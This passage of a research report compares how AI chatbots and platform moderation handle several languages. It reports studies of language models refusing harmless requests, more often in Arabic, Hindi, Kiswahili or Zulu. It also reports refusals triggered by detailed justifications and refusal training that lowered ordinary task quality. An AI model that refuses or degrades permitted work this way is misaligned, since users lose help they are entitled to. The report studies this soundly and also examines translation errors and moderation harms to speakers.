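| Kiswahili | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zulu | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kiswahili and Zulu account for 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals. If the model were equally likely to refuse in Zulu and in English, all eight refusals across those two languages would be in Zulu only about one time in 256. For the six refusals in Kiswahili, the same comparison with English gives one in 64. The differences are probably real, but how large they are is uncertain because the counts are small.

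Bad translation is an unlikely cause, because experts checked the translations. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4o didn't understand the requests, because it isn't among the 14 models whose accuracy *HealMed* reports. The researchers add that the differences may partly reflect each company's policies.

The other three models refused nothing in Kiswahili or Zulu. With 400 answers, zero refusals is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 0.75%. The test consists of medical questions that were not written to sound alarming, so the results provide little evidence about how these models handle a question containing *kuua* ("to kill").

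Poor answers were far more common than refusals. In a separate comparison, an automated judge scored ten models, eight of them open or specialised medical models, on the same kind of question. In English, 10% of answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Kiswahili and 60% in Zulu. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. By contrast, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on average in Thai, Kiswahili and Zulu as in the six better-resourced languages. They almost never refused, and they weren't giving large numbers of useless answers instead.

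*HealMed* gives no refusal rates for the eight weaker models. If they behave like the small models that Dahir tested in Somali, a speaker is more likely to get an unintelligible answer than a refusal.

### Anthropic's rates in seven languages

Developers can test far more prompts than most academic teams. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major Claude release, a long document that includes safety results. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 breaks down refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects by language:

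| Model | English | Russian | French | Chinese | Korean | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.35% | 0.54% | 0.56% | 0.82% | 1.06% | 1.09% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.59% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 1.49% | 1.35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.38% | 0.30% | 0.26% | 0.43% |

Opus 4.6 refused about 4 in 1,000 harmless requests in English and 11 in 1,000 in Arabic or Hindi, which is nearly three times as many but only seven more per 1,000. The system card gives no margins of error by language. Its margin for all seven languages together is 0.07 percentage points, which suggests a margin of roughly 0.2 points, or 2 in 1,000, for a single language if each had the same number of prompts. The gap between English and Arabic is therefore too large to be chance, but the gap between English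 and Russian could be.

None of these languages has as little data as Kiswahili or Zulu. Hindi comes closest, since it was among the seven languages with the least web text in *Translate, then Detect*. But Arabic's refusal rate is almost the same as Hindi's in Opus 4.6 and higher in Haiku 4.5, so in these figures refusal rates don't simply rise as data becomes scarcer.

Anthropic found that the models handled harmful requests about equally well in every language, and that English had the lowest rate of safe answers. The gap on harmless requests therefore looks more like a slightly stricter refusal threshold in Arabic and Hindi than a weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, the developer could correct it without losing much protection.

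Three later cards cover the same seven languages but report only a combined refusal rate. They are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, and the ones Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July and Anthropic later published for Claude Fable 5.1. Each gives one rate for the bare model, as developers reach it through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and another for the consumer service claude.ai, where the model also receives standing instructions. A combined rate still limits how badly any one language can do. If each language had a seventh of the prompts and every refusal fell in the same language, that language's rate would be seven times the combined one:

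| Model | Combined rate, API | Combined rate, claude.ai | Highest possible rate in one language, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 10.8% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 2.4% |

Fable 5.1 had a refusal rate of 0% through the API, so there was no gap between these languages. Sonnet 5's rate of 1.54% is high enough that the languages could differ considerably, although nothing suggests that all its refusals were in one language. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, refused 0.33% of 300 legitimate requests about elections. That is one refusal, which is too few to compare languages.

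Low refusal rates on these prompts don't guarantee low rates on harder ones. In the February card, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of the standard harmless prompts in English. When Anthropic added elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless questions, the same model refused 8.5% of them. It tended to treat a detailed explanation as an attempt to seem legitimate. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so the increase could be larger or smaller for a Hindi speaker who explains at length why they are asking.

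The three later cards also describe the models without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A separate classifier might block a harmless request that the model would have answered, and a Kiswahili speaker would experience that block much like a refusal. The refusal rates exclude any such blocks, as well as the false positives of guard models.

### Prompts chosen to provoke refusals

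Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, built MORBench, a test meant to be much harder. It has 8,400 prompts that look harmful but aren't, with 100 on each of 12 subjects in each of seven languages. One is a request for a humorous picture that makes fun of a politician while respecting the politician's rights. Small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 both refused it.

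The researchers had a language model write harmful prompts in each language and rewrite them as harmless ones. Other AI models removed any that still seemed harmful. From this pool, the researchers chose prompts whose internal representations resembled those of prompts that models had already wrongly refused. These are the percentages refused, before and after that selection:

| Model and prompts | English | Chinese | French | German | Italian | Japanese | Spanish |
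|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, whole pool | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 2 13B, MORBench | 33 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, whole pool | 5 | 14 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, MORBench | 9 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Baichuan2 13B, MORBench | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, MORBench | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 7% instead of 12% for Llama 2 in Japanese, while its other duplicate figures differ by a point at most.

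On MORBench, Llama 2 appears to refuse English speakers far more often than speakers of other languages. The smallest version (7 billion parameters) refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese ones and 1% of the Italian ones. But for the 13-billion-parameter version, nearly all of the gap between English and the other languages appeared when the researchers selected the benchmark's prompts from a larger pool. On the whole pool, that version refused 6% of prompts in English and between 3% and 7% in the other languages.

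This result may mean that the selection method worked better in English, or that Llama 2 has more blind spots in English, perhaps because it had more English safety training. The test can't show which explanation is right because the prompts differ from one language to another.

Pan and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that models are more cautious in languages with little safety data. As they point out, Llama 2 refused more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. But it refused most often in English, which makes up about 90% of its training data. DeepSeek-R1 14B refused most often in Chinese, one of its two main training languages, both before and after the selection.

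Some of the refusals are also defensible. DeepSeek-R1 declined a French request for a link to a simulated computer network containing a malware sample, but offered to explain how to set up a safe simulation. Pan and colleagues present this as a refusal of a harmless prompt, though it might not have counted under *HealMed*'s stricter definition.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that MORBench leaves out low-resource languages. The models it tests are also old by 2026 standards, so its refusal rates don't describe what users of current services face.

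### Requests to clean up hateful text

Im, Yuan and Färber asked models to rewrite hateful comments in neutral language while keeping their meaning. A false refusal can harm the person insulted as well as whoever asked for the rewrite, because the insult stays as it was.

Five small or medium-sized models processed comments in German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Spanish, a high-resource language, had the highest refusal rates, above 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Chinese had the lowest, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Overall, refusals were less common in most of these languages than in English.

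The comments came from a different dataset in each language, which could explain much of the difference. In English alone, the model Mixtral refused 3.7% of the comments in one dataset and 32.5% in another, so the Spanish result may reflect the particular comments rather than the language. Im and colleagues express the same reservation.

They also counted answers that added moral advice, using another model, Phi-4, to identify them. Phi-4's labels matched one human annotator's on 83.5% of a sample of 200 English outputs, while the two human annotators agreed on 94.5%. The true rates could therefore differ somewhat from the published ones.

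Refusals also varied with the subject of the comment. In English, comments about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the datasets. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. In French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, political ideology was the most over-represented subject. A moderator who handles abuse about politics would probably meet more refusals than the overall rates suggest, whatever the language.

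### Switching translation on and off

The most direct way to test whether translation causes false refusals would be to run the same harmless messages through the same system with and without the translation step. None of the studies covered here did this for a low-resource language. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* made such a comparison for paraphrasing, but in English. *Translate, then Detect* compared translated and original text, but only by AUC.

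The closest evidence comes from Im and colleagues, who translated English comments from one dataset into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in Chinese, and translated the results back into English. In this experiment, translation cut false refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%, a drop of about nine-tenths.

Im and colleagues suspect that low refusal rates in Chinese reflect weaker recognition of harmful text, not better judgment. If so, translating the comments into Chinese may have reduced refusals only because GPT-4o mini is worse at detecting harmful text in that language. The translation could also have softened some of the insults. The researchers didn't check whether translation would also make the model comply with requests it should refuse, and they advise caution about using the method in real systems.

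A translate-first pipeline for Kiswahili does the reverse, translating messages into English. If models detect harm most readily in English, this could increase false refusals even when the translation is perfect. It could also reduce them by replacing a Kiswahili question the model handles poorly with a clear English one. GPT-4o's refusals in Kiswahili and Zulu would be a good place to look for such a reduction, but *HealMed* didn't translate the refused questions back into English to see whether the model would answer them.

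A proper test would need harmless Kiswahili messages written by native speakers, including some that innocently mention killing, drugs or weapons. Kiswahili readers would have to sort the replies into refusals, useful answers and answers to the wrong question. The test would also need harmful messages, to check that fewer refusals don't mean less protection. To reliably distinguish a 1% refusal rate from a 2% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 harmless messages in each condition, nearly six times as many as *HealMed* used per language. They might need fewer if they ran every message through both versions of the system.

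## Evidence from deployed services

Companies seldom publish moderation error rates by language. Evidence about live services therefore comes mostly from commissioned reviews, interviews, surveys and news reports, which describe wrongly removed posts, ignored threats and, in one case, an arrest. Machine translation clearly caused only a few of these harms. Policies, classifiers and a shortage of reviewers who knew the right dialect seem to have caused more of them, often in combination.

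### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict that included Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. After complaints that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, called for an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta then commissioned *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* from the consultancy BSR (2022).

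BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on human and automated enforcement. It published no error rates because it judged the data too weak to disclose in detail. It also had no baseline, since nobody had measured what share of posts in Israel and Palestine broke Meta's rules.

The review distinguishes over-enforcement (false positives), meaning wrongful removals and penalties, from under-enforcement (misses), meaning violations that Meta left up. BSR found both errors in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic, relative to the number of speakers in the region, and missed more violations in Hebrew.

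BSR attributed Meta's failure to catch harmful Hebrew posts largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, which Meta had for Arabic, and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. The targets of Hebrew incitement presumably included many Palestinians, who could therefore be harmed both as writers of Arabic and as targets of Hebrew posts. Meta also left up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

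BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic. The Arabic classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. These causes are connected because Meta trained the classifiers on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers regularly misread a Palestinian expression, the classifier learns the mistake, much as a guard model learns a translator's errors from translated training data.

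Meta's policy also contributed. It banned praise of organisations Meta had designated as dangerous, and made no exception for Hamas in its role as the government of Gaza. A resident who praised a decision by the local authorities could break the rule even if reviewers understood the post perfectly.

The penalties increased the harm from wrongful removals. Each removal could add a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the user's later posts harder to find. Strikes for mentioning designated organisations carried especially heavy penalties, and wrongful strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed. Cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta didn't have enough Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle them.

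The number of errors per speaker depends on how much people post as well as on how accurate the filter is. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write ten harmless posts each, 1,000 Hebrew speakers write five each, and a filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in both languages. Arabic speakers then lose 100 posts and Hebrew speakers lose 50, even though the false positive rate is the same. BSR's finding is therefore stronger evidence of a heavier burden on Arabic speakers than of a higher false positive rate in Arabic.

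BSR found unintentional bias at Meta against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias. None of its explanations for this bias involves machine translation. The review supports concerns about dialects and unequal classifiers, but it isn't evidence that translating posts before checking them causes harm.

### What Meta reported in 2025

In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it said it was following before the review. One was still in progress, and Meta planned no further action on the other four.

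The main change for Arabic speakers came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of a post and gives priority to reviewers likely to understand it. Meta had concluded that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise, and it expects fewer errors, but it gives no error rates from before or after the change. The benefit also depends on how well the system recognises dialects, which may be difficult to identify in short posts or in Arabic typed in Latin letters.

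The update covers only the five recommendations that were still open in mid-2024. BSR's advice on Hebrew classifiers was not among them, so the update contains no evidence of how well Meta now detects harm in Hebrew.

Meta also dropped two proposals that would have helped people identify errors. One was to explain more precisely why a post had received a strike. Meta said it already did so in the vast majority of cases and had higher priorities than covering the rest. The other was to track hate speech by the group it attacks. Without such figures, Meta can't easily tell whether it misses more hate speech against one group, such as Muslims, Jews or Arabs, than against another.

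### A lower threshold for Palestinian comments

The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes a case in which the threshold for removing comments differed by place. Meta normally required its systems to reach 80% certainty that an Instagram comment was inflammatory before removing it. During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Meta lowered the requirement to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

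If the scores were accurate probabilities, three in four comments that only just reached the 25% threshold would be harmless, compared with one in five at the usual threshold. A harmless comment that scored 0.35, like the clumsier translation of the Mombasa parent's question, would stay visible in Israel but not in the Palestinian territories.

The stated aim of the change was to prevent hostile speech. The Middle East Institute concludes that it significantly stifled Palestinian expression, but gives no count of harmless comments removed. The immediate cause was a policy decision, but classifier errors on Palestinian Arabic would make its effects worse, because more harmless comments would score above 25%.

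### Two mistranslations

In October 2023, an Instagram user tested a translation error that a Palestinian friend had told him about. He described himself in his profile as Palestinian and added a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". When he pressed "see translation", Instagram displayed "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", as the BBC reported in *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* (2023). He said the fault lasted at least three hours.

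Meta apologised for what it called "inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed the problem. Six days later, it hadn't explained the cause, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The profile contained no word for "terrorist" and nothing about fighting, so the error looks like the added toxicity that researchers have measured in other translators. The translator may have learned an association between "Palestinian" and "terrorist" from its training data, but this is unconfirmed without an explanation from Meta.

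Instagram offered the translation to people reading the profile, and neither news report suggests that a safety layer used it. The harm was that Instagram attributed to a user a statement he hadn't made. A translate-first pipeline with the same fault would have passed the word "terrorists" to its English classifier.

The second mistranslation led to an arrest. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, with a caption wishing people good morning in Arabic. Israeli police relied on Facebook's automatic translation, took the caption to mean "hurt them" and arrested him (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The photograph added to their suspicion because attackers had used bulldozers in the past. The police realised their mistake while questioning him and released him.

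A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid's newspaper, *The Times of Israel*, both the arrest on suspicion of incitement and the release. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported other details, including that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Police would neither confirm nor deny the *Haaretz* account, according to the Arab News article *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

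How the translator made the mistake is less clear. Magid reports that a single letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from "hurt them". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes *Haaretz* as saying that Facebook produced "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, but finds the newspaper's description of the error puzzling.

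The translation and the decision to act on it without asking anyone who read Arabic were both direct causes of this arrest. The police used the translator much as a translate-first pipeline does, except that officers judged the translated text instead of a classifier. Nothing in the reports suggests that Facebook itself flagged the post.

### Reviewers who read translations

The clearest evidence that platforms translate posts before judging them comes from an 18-month project by the Center for Democracy & Technology. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

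Tamil has over 80 million speakers. In *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) report that platforms sometimes machine-translate posts into English and give reviewers the result without telling them the original language. At other times, reviewers see the original post but can't read it, so they use a translation tool. A policy lead at an American social media company said that the platform's built-in translators were known to work badly in India's regional languages.

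Some American companies also assign posts to reviewers at random instead of by language, to keep decisions consistent around the world. A Tamil post could therefore reach a reviewer in Europe who needs a translation, even when the company employs reviewers who speak Tamil.

A reviewer who doesn't know that a text was translated has no reason to suspect that an odd phrase came from the translator, or to ask a Tamil speaker about it.

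Quechua is a group of languages with around 10 million speakers in the Andes. A representative of a social media company told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Many of the language researchers interviewed were surprised, because they didn't think the technology was ready. Quechua has several varieties, some very different from one another, and people spell the same words in different ways.

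Former Quechua moderators described a second problem, with the rules themselves. Their company had written its policies in English and then translated them into Spanish. Some offensive terms in the policies were irrelevant to Quechua, and some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent. The moderators understood these insults but said they left harmful posts up because they could find no rule that the posts clearly broke.

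Some users posted in Quechua what a platform might remove in Spanish, because moderation in Quechua was weak. This gave them more freedom to speak, but users also reported more harassment when they posted in Quechua. Weak moderation can therefore help people who want to discuss politics while harming people whom others insult.

These interviews establish that platforms have used translation in this way, but not how often it changed a decision. The Tamil study included 17 in-depth interviews. Neither study names the companies. Nobody outside the companies has compared reviewers' decisions on the translations with those of people who read the originals.

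### Reviewers who speak another variety

Moderators of posts in Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of North Africa, usually read them without translation but still misunderstand some. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators. Companies assigned the moderators posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian might have to judge a video from the Gulf. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a lack of understanding of the language.

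The pace of work made this harder. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had 20 seconds to a minute to decide on each. In the wider project, moderators described daily quotas of 700 to 1,000 items. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item, which is little time to look up an unfamiliar expression or consult a colleague.

A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that many models performed worse on Moroccan and Algerian Arabic than on the formal standard language. Other researchers said that companies recruited people who didn't speak Maghrebi dialects to label training data.

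The same problem arises in Kiswahili, where a word's meaning can differ between countries. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), based on 23 interviews and a survey, found that outsourcing companies in Nairobi hire mainly Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa. A Kenyan reviewer might therefore mistake a Tanzanian's friendly greeting for an insult, although the study gives no count of such errors.

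Poor responses to reports harmed Kiswahili speakers too. A Tanzanian content creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated one of her relatives, but it was still online a month later. She then emailed a contact at Meta, and the account disappeared in less than two hours. She believed the delay happened because the account was in Kiswahili. But the quick removal suggests Meta could recognise the violation once someone looked at it, so the main obstacle may have been the reporting system.

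Differences between countries can also be deliberate. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. For Arabic content, moderators removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allowed the same video from Tunisia. A user who compared notes with someone abroad might suspect a language error, although the reviewer had followed the rules.

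### One meaning for words that have several

People usually translate the Arabic word *shaheed* as "martyr". It can honour someone who died carrying out an attack, but people also use it for victims of attacks, crimes and accidents, and it's a common name. Meta treated the word as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, whatever the rest of the post said, so a news report or a critical discussion could break the rule.

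The Oversight Board examined this practice in a policy advisory opinion in March 2024. Meta had told the Board that *shaheed* led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board concluded that Meta was restricting legitimate speech, and advised it to remove such posts only if they contained signals of violence or broke another rule. In July 2024, Meta agreed to end the blanket ban.

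This could happen even when translators read a post correctly, because Meta's policy fixed one meaning in advance and moderators who knew better still had to apply it. Not all of the many removals were errors, because some of those posts did praise attackers.

A blocklist had a similar effect on the hashtag #AlAqsa in May 2021, when people were using it to discuss events at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. An outsourced worker had added the hashtag to Meta's blocklist after drawing on a US Treasury list of sanctioned groups that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The platform then hid the hashtag from search results. BSR attributed this to poor oversight of the people who could edit the blocklist.

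Content creators in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people say in prayer and to express joy. One researcher at a social media company thought that engineers had trained the system without help from anyone familiar with the phrase. If so, hiding the comments would be a classifier error, but neither the creators nor the researcher had evidence from inside Instagram.

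Tamil speakers in Bhatia and Elswah's study described similar removals of names and images linked to the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that Sri Lanka defeated in 2009 and that some governments and platforms list as terrorist. One said that platforms removed photographs of shopfronts bearing the common name Prabhakaran, also the name of the group's leader. Another said that a platform removed a friend's post showing gloriosa lilies, a symbol of Tamil nationalism. The post was captioned "We remember and resist", so the platform may have judged the flowers and the caption together.

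### What users experienced

The surveys show how widespread complaints are in the four languages. These are the main results from Elswah and colleagues, with the language groups in order of reported removals:

| Language group | People surveyed | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% | 77% |
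| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 50% | 76% |

Tamil speakers were more than twice as likely as Kiswahili speakers to report a removal or restriction. They also fared worse when they reported other people's posts. About 63% of Tamil speakers who had reported a post said that reporting hadn't helped and the content had stayed up. Among Kiswahili speakers who had reported a post, about 46% said that the platform had acted. One Tamil journalist said that platforms left up death threats she had reported in Tamil but removed her screenshots of the abuse.

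Both kinds of complaint would be expected if moderators and classifiers struggle to tell harmful Tamil from harmless Tamil. But the complaints may also concern different topics. Tamil respondents mostly described their removed posts as political, and Indian and Sri Lankan laws allow governments to demand removals, so platforms may have understood many of these posts and removed them anyway.

The survey evidence is inconclusive. Partner organisations distributed the surveys to frequent social media users, so the respondents don't represent all speakers. Nobody checked whether the removals were mistaken, and the 58% removal rate could include posts that broke the rules. The Quechua group also included people who post only in Spanish, so its 42% figure doesn't measure how platforms treat Quechua text.

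Users' explanations are even weaker evidence of cause. Of 83 Tamil speakers who gave a reason for a removal, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, 12 said they had broken its rules, and only one thought the platform didn't understand their language. Yet company staff said machine translation was part of the review of Tamil posts. Users who don't know their posts are translated can't identify translation as the cause, and they may mistake a technical error for a political decision.

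A drop in views is just as hard to interpret. A Moroccan influencer told Elswah that her Instagram stories usually reached 20,000 people but barely 1,000 when she mentioned Palestine. The cause could have been a hidden penalty, a classifier error, a lack of interest among her followers or a technical fault. In October 2023, Meta blamed a bug for reducing the reach of reshared stories and said it affected accounts worldwide, whatever their subject.

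Companies may also have tools that they don't disclose. After the Easter Sunday attacks in Sri Lanka in 2019, critics accused one American company of having no hate speech classifiers for Tamil or Sinhala. A former policy employee told Bhatia and Elswah that the company eventually deployed one, called "Green Lantern", but didn't publicize it. The employee wasn't sure whether the company had earlier lacked the technology or been unwilling to use it.

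### Accuracy figures under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish, for each official EU language, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation and the number of people they assign to moderate content. This covers 24 languages, including Maltese and Irish, which have relatively little digital text. It doesn't cover Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua, even though many people in Europe speak Arabic or Tamil.

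A platform's reported accuracy depends on how it counts removals that nobody appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in one language, users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and reviewers restore 600 posts. If the platform treats every other removal as correct, it can report 94% accuracy. But if the unappealed removals were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, the true figure would be 40%.

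This method would make moderation look more accurate in languages whose speakers find it hard to appeal. Suppose that in a second language the platform also removes 10,000 posts, but users appeal against only 200 removals and reviewers restore 120 posts. Appeals succeed at the same 60% rate, yet the reported accuracy rises to 98.8%. Elswah and colleagues found that platforms often don't translate their policies, which makes it harder for users to understand a removal and challenge it.

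Appeals and removal counts also leave out harmful posts that the system missed. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of this under-enforcement, because it is hard to establish how much harmful content goes undetected. To estimate it, a platform would need native speakers to label a random sample of all posts in a language, including those it left up.

These records also omit posts that people never write. In Elswah's focus groups, North African users repeatedly said they think twice before creating any content, to avoid a removal or restriction. If Arabic speakers stop discussing a subject, wrongful removals on that subject may fall even though the filter hasn't improved.

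Outsiders usually can't check individual decisions either, because the platform has removed the posts. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of censored Arabic posts on Facebook, describes a typical dispute in which users claimed that Facebook was deleting Arabic posts that mostly supported the Palestinian side, and Facebook replied that the posts broke its community standards. To determine whether translation was to blame, an investigator would need the original post, any translation the system produced, the classifier's score, the threshold, the rule applied and the reviewer's language skills. None of the reviews, surveys and news reports described here provides all of these for any removed post.

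## What the remedies achieve and what they cost

An operator can try to reduce these errors by training its chat model to refuse in more languages, buying a better translator, paying native speakers for training examples, setting a threshold for each language, adding a second check or hiring reviewers. The operator usually pays for these measures, but users can also face longer waits or worse answers.

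### Refusal training in 12 languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) measures how such training changes both safety and usefulness. The researchers started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that others had modified to stop refusing. They trained these models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Each pair contained a refusal of a harmful request and an answer that complied, and the refusal was always the preferred answer.

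The test had 1,400 harmful requests in each language. The study counts English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. None of these is as short of data as Hausa or Somali. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer:

| Version of the model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
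|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Trained in all 12 languages (34,668 examples) | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trained in the six high-resource languages (17,334) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Trained in English only (2,889) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Trained in all but English (31,779) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

For the larger model, training in all 12 languages worked best. English-only training almost eliminated harmful answers in English, but it raised the share of requests that the model answered harmfully from 7.4% to 19.8% in Slovenian and from 2.4% to 13.5% in Slovak. An operator who tested only in English would have missed these increases.

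Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the 12-language mix as the safest for both models, but in their table it was the least safe of the four mixes for the smaller model in low-resource languages. In separate runs with one language at a time, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests with English examples and 8.1% with the same number of Latvian examples. The four mixes also differ up to twelvefold in size, so comparing them can't separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding examples.

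Some harmful answers may have gone uncounted because Llama Guard 3, one of the guard models that judged the answers, officially supports none of the six low-resource languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) also warns that tests in poorly supported languages often do not distinguish safety from basic grammatical failure.

### Safer, but worse at ordinary tasks

The researchers also gave the models 50 short harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request. Another AI model rated how correctly each answer did the task, from 1 to 5:

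| Version of the model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.93 | 2.67 | 4.60 | 4.01 |
| Refusals removed | 3.76 | 2.05 | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| Trained in all 12 languages | 3.64 | 1.71 | 4.32 | 3.31 |

The 12-language training lowered the smaller model's ratings by 0.12 points in high-resource languages and 0.34 in low-resource ones. The larger model's ratings fell more, by 0.21 and 0.84 points, perhaps because the smaller model was already close to the minimum score. Most of the larger model's loss was in Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, where its ratings fell by between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point in every language tested, but the test didn't include Slovenian or Latvian.

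One possible explanation is that the larger model began to refuse harmless tasks. Its average fluency rating in low-resource languages rose from 4.01 to 4.46 while its correctness fell, and a polite refusal would be fluent but wouldn't do the task. Every request in the training data was meant to be harmful and had a refusal as the right answer, so the data had no examples of requests the model should help with. But Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't count false refusals, so this is a guess.

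Suppose a service replaces the original 70B model with the one trained in all 12 languages and receives 100,000 messages in Latvian. If 500 of them are harmful requests like those in the test, harmful answers fall from 28 to six. The other 99,500 messages are ordinary, and the average rating for ordinary tasks in Latvian falls from 3.84 to 2.58. In English, it falls only from 4.80 to 4.56. Latvian speakers would therefore get 22 fewer harmful answers but noticeably worse help with almost everything else.

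After the 12-language training, the smaller model also often answered in the wrong language. About 70% of its replies to harmful requests in low-resource languages were in the user's language, compared with nearly 100% for the original model, so some users would get a refusal they couldn't read.

The ratings are only rough evidence. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that AI judges score answers differently depending on the language. Krasnodębska and colleagues' tables also give identical fluency and correctness scores in several places, including the smaller model's low-resource scores before training, so one set may have been copied from the other by mistake.

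Translation recovered some of the lost quality. When the researchers translated the tasks into English and the answers back, the smaller model's ratings in low-resource languages improved, even for the original version. The larger model didn't benefit, so translation may help users of a cheap model more than users of an expensive one.

### Better translators and native-written examples

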